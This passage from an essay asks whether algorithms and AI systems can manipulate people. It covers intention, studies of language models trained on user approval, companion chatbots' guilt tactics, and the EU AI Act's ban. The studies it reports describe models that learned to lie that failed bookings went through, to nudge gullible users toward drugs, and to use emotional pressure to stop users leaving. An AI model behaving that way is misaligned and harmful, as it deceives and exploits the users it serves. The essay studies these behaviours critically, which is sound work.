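However, on the generous reading, too many things have intentions. A thermostat can turn the heating on or leave it off, and it can register when the room is warm. If a stored number counts as foresight and reaching the set temperature counts as a benefit, we could easily build a thermostat that intends to warm the room. If foresight requires actual expectation, neither the program nor the thermostat intends anything. The definition helps identify which results a system's behaviour is directed at, but it doesn't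 establish whether such direction amounts to trying.

Zachary Kenton and his colleagues, whom Carroll's group also discuss, suggest a more demanding test, in which an agent is roughly a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. The program passes, because if users got tired of the guilty reminder and only 40 in every thousand came back, it would switch to "Ciao! Got ten minutes?" Neither the orchid nor the patient's panic can do this. But the program can switch only between the four sentences on its list. A chatbot that moved from guilt to flattery, and then to inventing a special offer, would look much more like Joan mentioning her bad hip once her presents had stopped working.

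The test also gives different results at different times. Suppose the company turns off the counting and leaves the fourth reminder in place for good. Nothing will change if people stop responding to it, so any aim the program had is gone, just as the Marquise no longer had an aim when she flattered her gardener out of habit. But the explanatory condition still applies, because the reminder is there as a result of how it affected people in the trial.

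More recent technical work also tends to describe manipulation as aimed at a goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as a system's "covertly steering" what a user believes, feels or decides towards an objective hidden from the user. By this definition, the Italian app probably isn't manipulative, since everyone knows what a language app's reminders are for. Users may not notice that guilt is what moves them, but the definition only requires the objective to be hidden, not the means of influence. Nagging and guilt trips between people raise the same difficulty for the definition, because their purpose is often obvious.

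### Systems that learned to influence people

Unlike the Italian app, which only chooses between sentences a person has written, language models can produce new ones. Researchers have tested what happens when they train such models on people's approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained it on those ratings and repeated the process several times, without ever instructing it to manipulate anyone.

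In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings if the model told them about it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to discourage them from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to discourage people from booking.

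In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2 percent gave good ratings to replies that encouraged this, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage them while giving the other users sensible advice.

This is much like the evidence that would persuade us about Joan. The model mainly encourages people who are likely to reward it, as she might give her biggest presents to relatives who neglect her. But the evidence about the model is weaker, because we know that the training process adjusts to the ratings but not whether the finished model does. If the company stopped training it and gullible users began to hate being encouraged, it might go on encouraging them. It would then have a habit shaped by past ratings, but no aim of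 its own.

Williams and colleagues had the model write down some reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it showed an open willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. The researchers say this would seem to be evidence of an intent to manipulate if taken at face value. They draw no firm conclusion, because what a model writes may not reflect how it arrived at its reply. Joan's account of her presents was weak evidence for a similar reason.

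These users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and had some of the users reward harmful replies. So the experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to steer people in ways nobody specified, but not how often this happens in products that people use.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a procedure closer to the Italian app's. A language model wrote two sales pitches for a product, twenty simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. In one version, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. After this training, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent for one model and fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent for the other model they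 tested. In sales, misrepresentation rose for both models, but in this version only from 0.91 to 1.27 percent and from 2.28 to 2.60 percent.

The sales results carried over to people to some extent. When human participants compared one model's product descriptions from before and after this training, they preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases. But this doesn't establish that false claims persuaded them. The training may have favoured a livelier style, with more exaggeration as a side effect. The explanatory condition requires the misleading parts to be there because they work. To show this, the researchers would have to compare pitches that differed only in those parts.

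The same question arises when chatbots use guilt. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps that offer chatbots as companions. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. We can't determine from the replies whether anyone at these companies chose the wording or the chatbots learned it in training.

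In one of their experiments, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages if the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, and 0.93 if it replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Anger explained at least part of the difference, as when people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Guilt didn't explain it, even though the reply sounds like a guilt trip. The researchers suspected in advance that a single short conversation might not create enough of a bond for guilt to matter, so guilt may still work on someone who has used an app for a year. But we can't tell from the wording of "We waited for you yesterday" that it works by making people feel guilty. We could stipulate this in the invented case, but a real company would have to ask its users.

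### Changing the concept on purpose

Pepp and her co-authors also suggest that we could revise the concept of manipulation. They borrow what the philosopher Sally Haslanger calls an ameliorative approach, in which we ask what legitimate purposes a concept has and then look for the concept that would serve them best. If we talk about manipulation partly to identify, criticize and reduce a worrying kind of influence, a concept that leaves out algorithms may serve that purpose badly. So perhaps "manipulate" shouldn't imply an intention, even if it currently does.

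The explanatory condition has a practical advantage here. A manager who knows that the guilt-inducing reminder is there *because* it works knows that she has to change what the program counts as well as delete the reminder. If the reminder had been on the list by chance, deleting it would probably be enough. But if the company only deletes it, the program will still select whatever brings people back, so when the copywriter writes ten new reminders, the next winner may well be another one that makes people feel guilty. Something like this happened in the booking experiment, where removing the lies left the model discouraging people from booking.

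The main objection is that the revised concept would have much less to do with vice and blame. A program can't deny an accusation or apologise, and it has no character that could show the vice Baron describes. If "manipulate" covered programs as well as people, learning that something had manipulated us wouldn't tell us that anybody had done anything wrong. Some companies might like this, because they could admit that their algorithms had manipulated people as if they were reporting a routine technical fault.

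Defenders of the revision could reply that "manipulate" would then work like "kill", which we apply to lightning without blaming it. We could also keep using "manipulative" only for people when we are talking about character. A Cardiff University paper argues that naming the algorithm as the manipulator makes responsibility clearer, because we can stop looking for an engineer with bad intentions and ask whether the company took enough care. That question is sensible, but we can ask it without deciding that the algorithm manipulates anyone, just as we can ask whether a factory took enough care with its chemicals.

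People use the concept of manipulation to accuse each other as well as to identify harmful influences, and the accused need a fair way to answer. If we responded to cases like Instagram by dropping the attempt condition for everyone, the patient whose panic kept her nurse on the ward could no longer defend herself by showing that she wasn't trying to keep the nurse there. Dropping the condition only for machines would avoid this problem and may be the best form of the proposal, but it more or less amounts to using one word for two concepts.

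### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans the sale or use of AI systems that apply subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, which causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

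"Or the effect" means that nobody has to aim at distorting behaviour, but "purposefully" seems to require a purpose. The two are logically compatible, because people can use a manipulative technique on purpose and distort someone's behaviour much more than they meant to. For example, Irving might sulk to get Tonya to stay in for one evening and find that she has given up seeing her friends. But if the provision covers only cases like this, it doesn't cover the product manager who never looks at her reminders.

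*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which appeared while the Act was still a draft, proposes a wider reading. It uses Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, which it says doesn't require a system to reason and plan as people do. Including intent is meant to separate systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so systematically. On this reading, the Italian app wasn't using a purposefully manipulative technique during the trial but may have been afterwards.

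The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* goes further and concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The Act's preamble supports only part of this. It states that a company need not intend to cause significant harm, but someone can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) should help authorities apply the ban consistently, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted when the draft came out that the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still read "purposefully" more narrowly.

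The Italian app is almost certainly legal on any of these readings, because ten minutes of unwanted grammar practice isn't significant harm. Suppose a betting company uses the same program. It sends "We waited for you yesterday" to people who have been trying to stop gambling, and some of them go back and lose their rent money. That harm is significant, so if the other conditions hold, whether the company has broken the law may depend on what "purposefully" means.

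If manipulation requires someone at the company to mean to manipulate people, the company would be legally safer if nobody there ever read the reminders or asked why they worked, and it would be strange for the law to encourage that. Baron's account avoids this problem even though it requires an aim. The company is trying to get people to bet, and it clearly shows too little concern for them if it deliberately avoids finding out how it succeeds.
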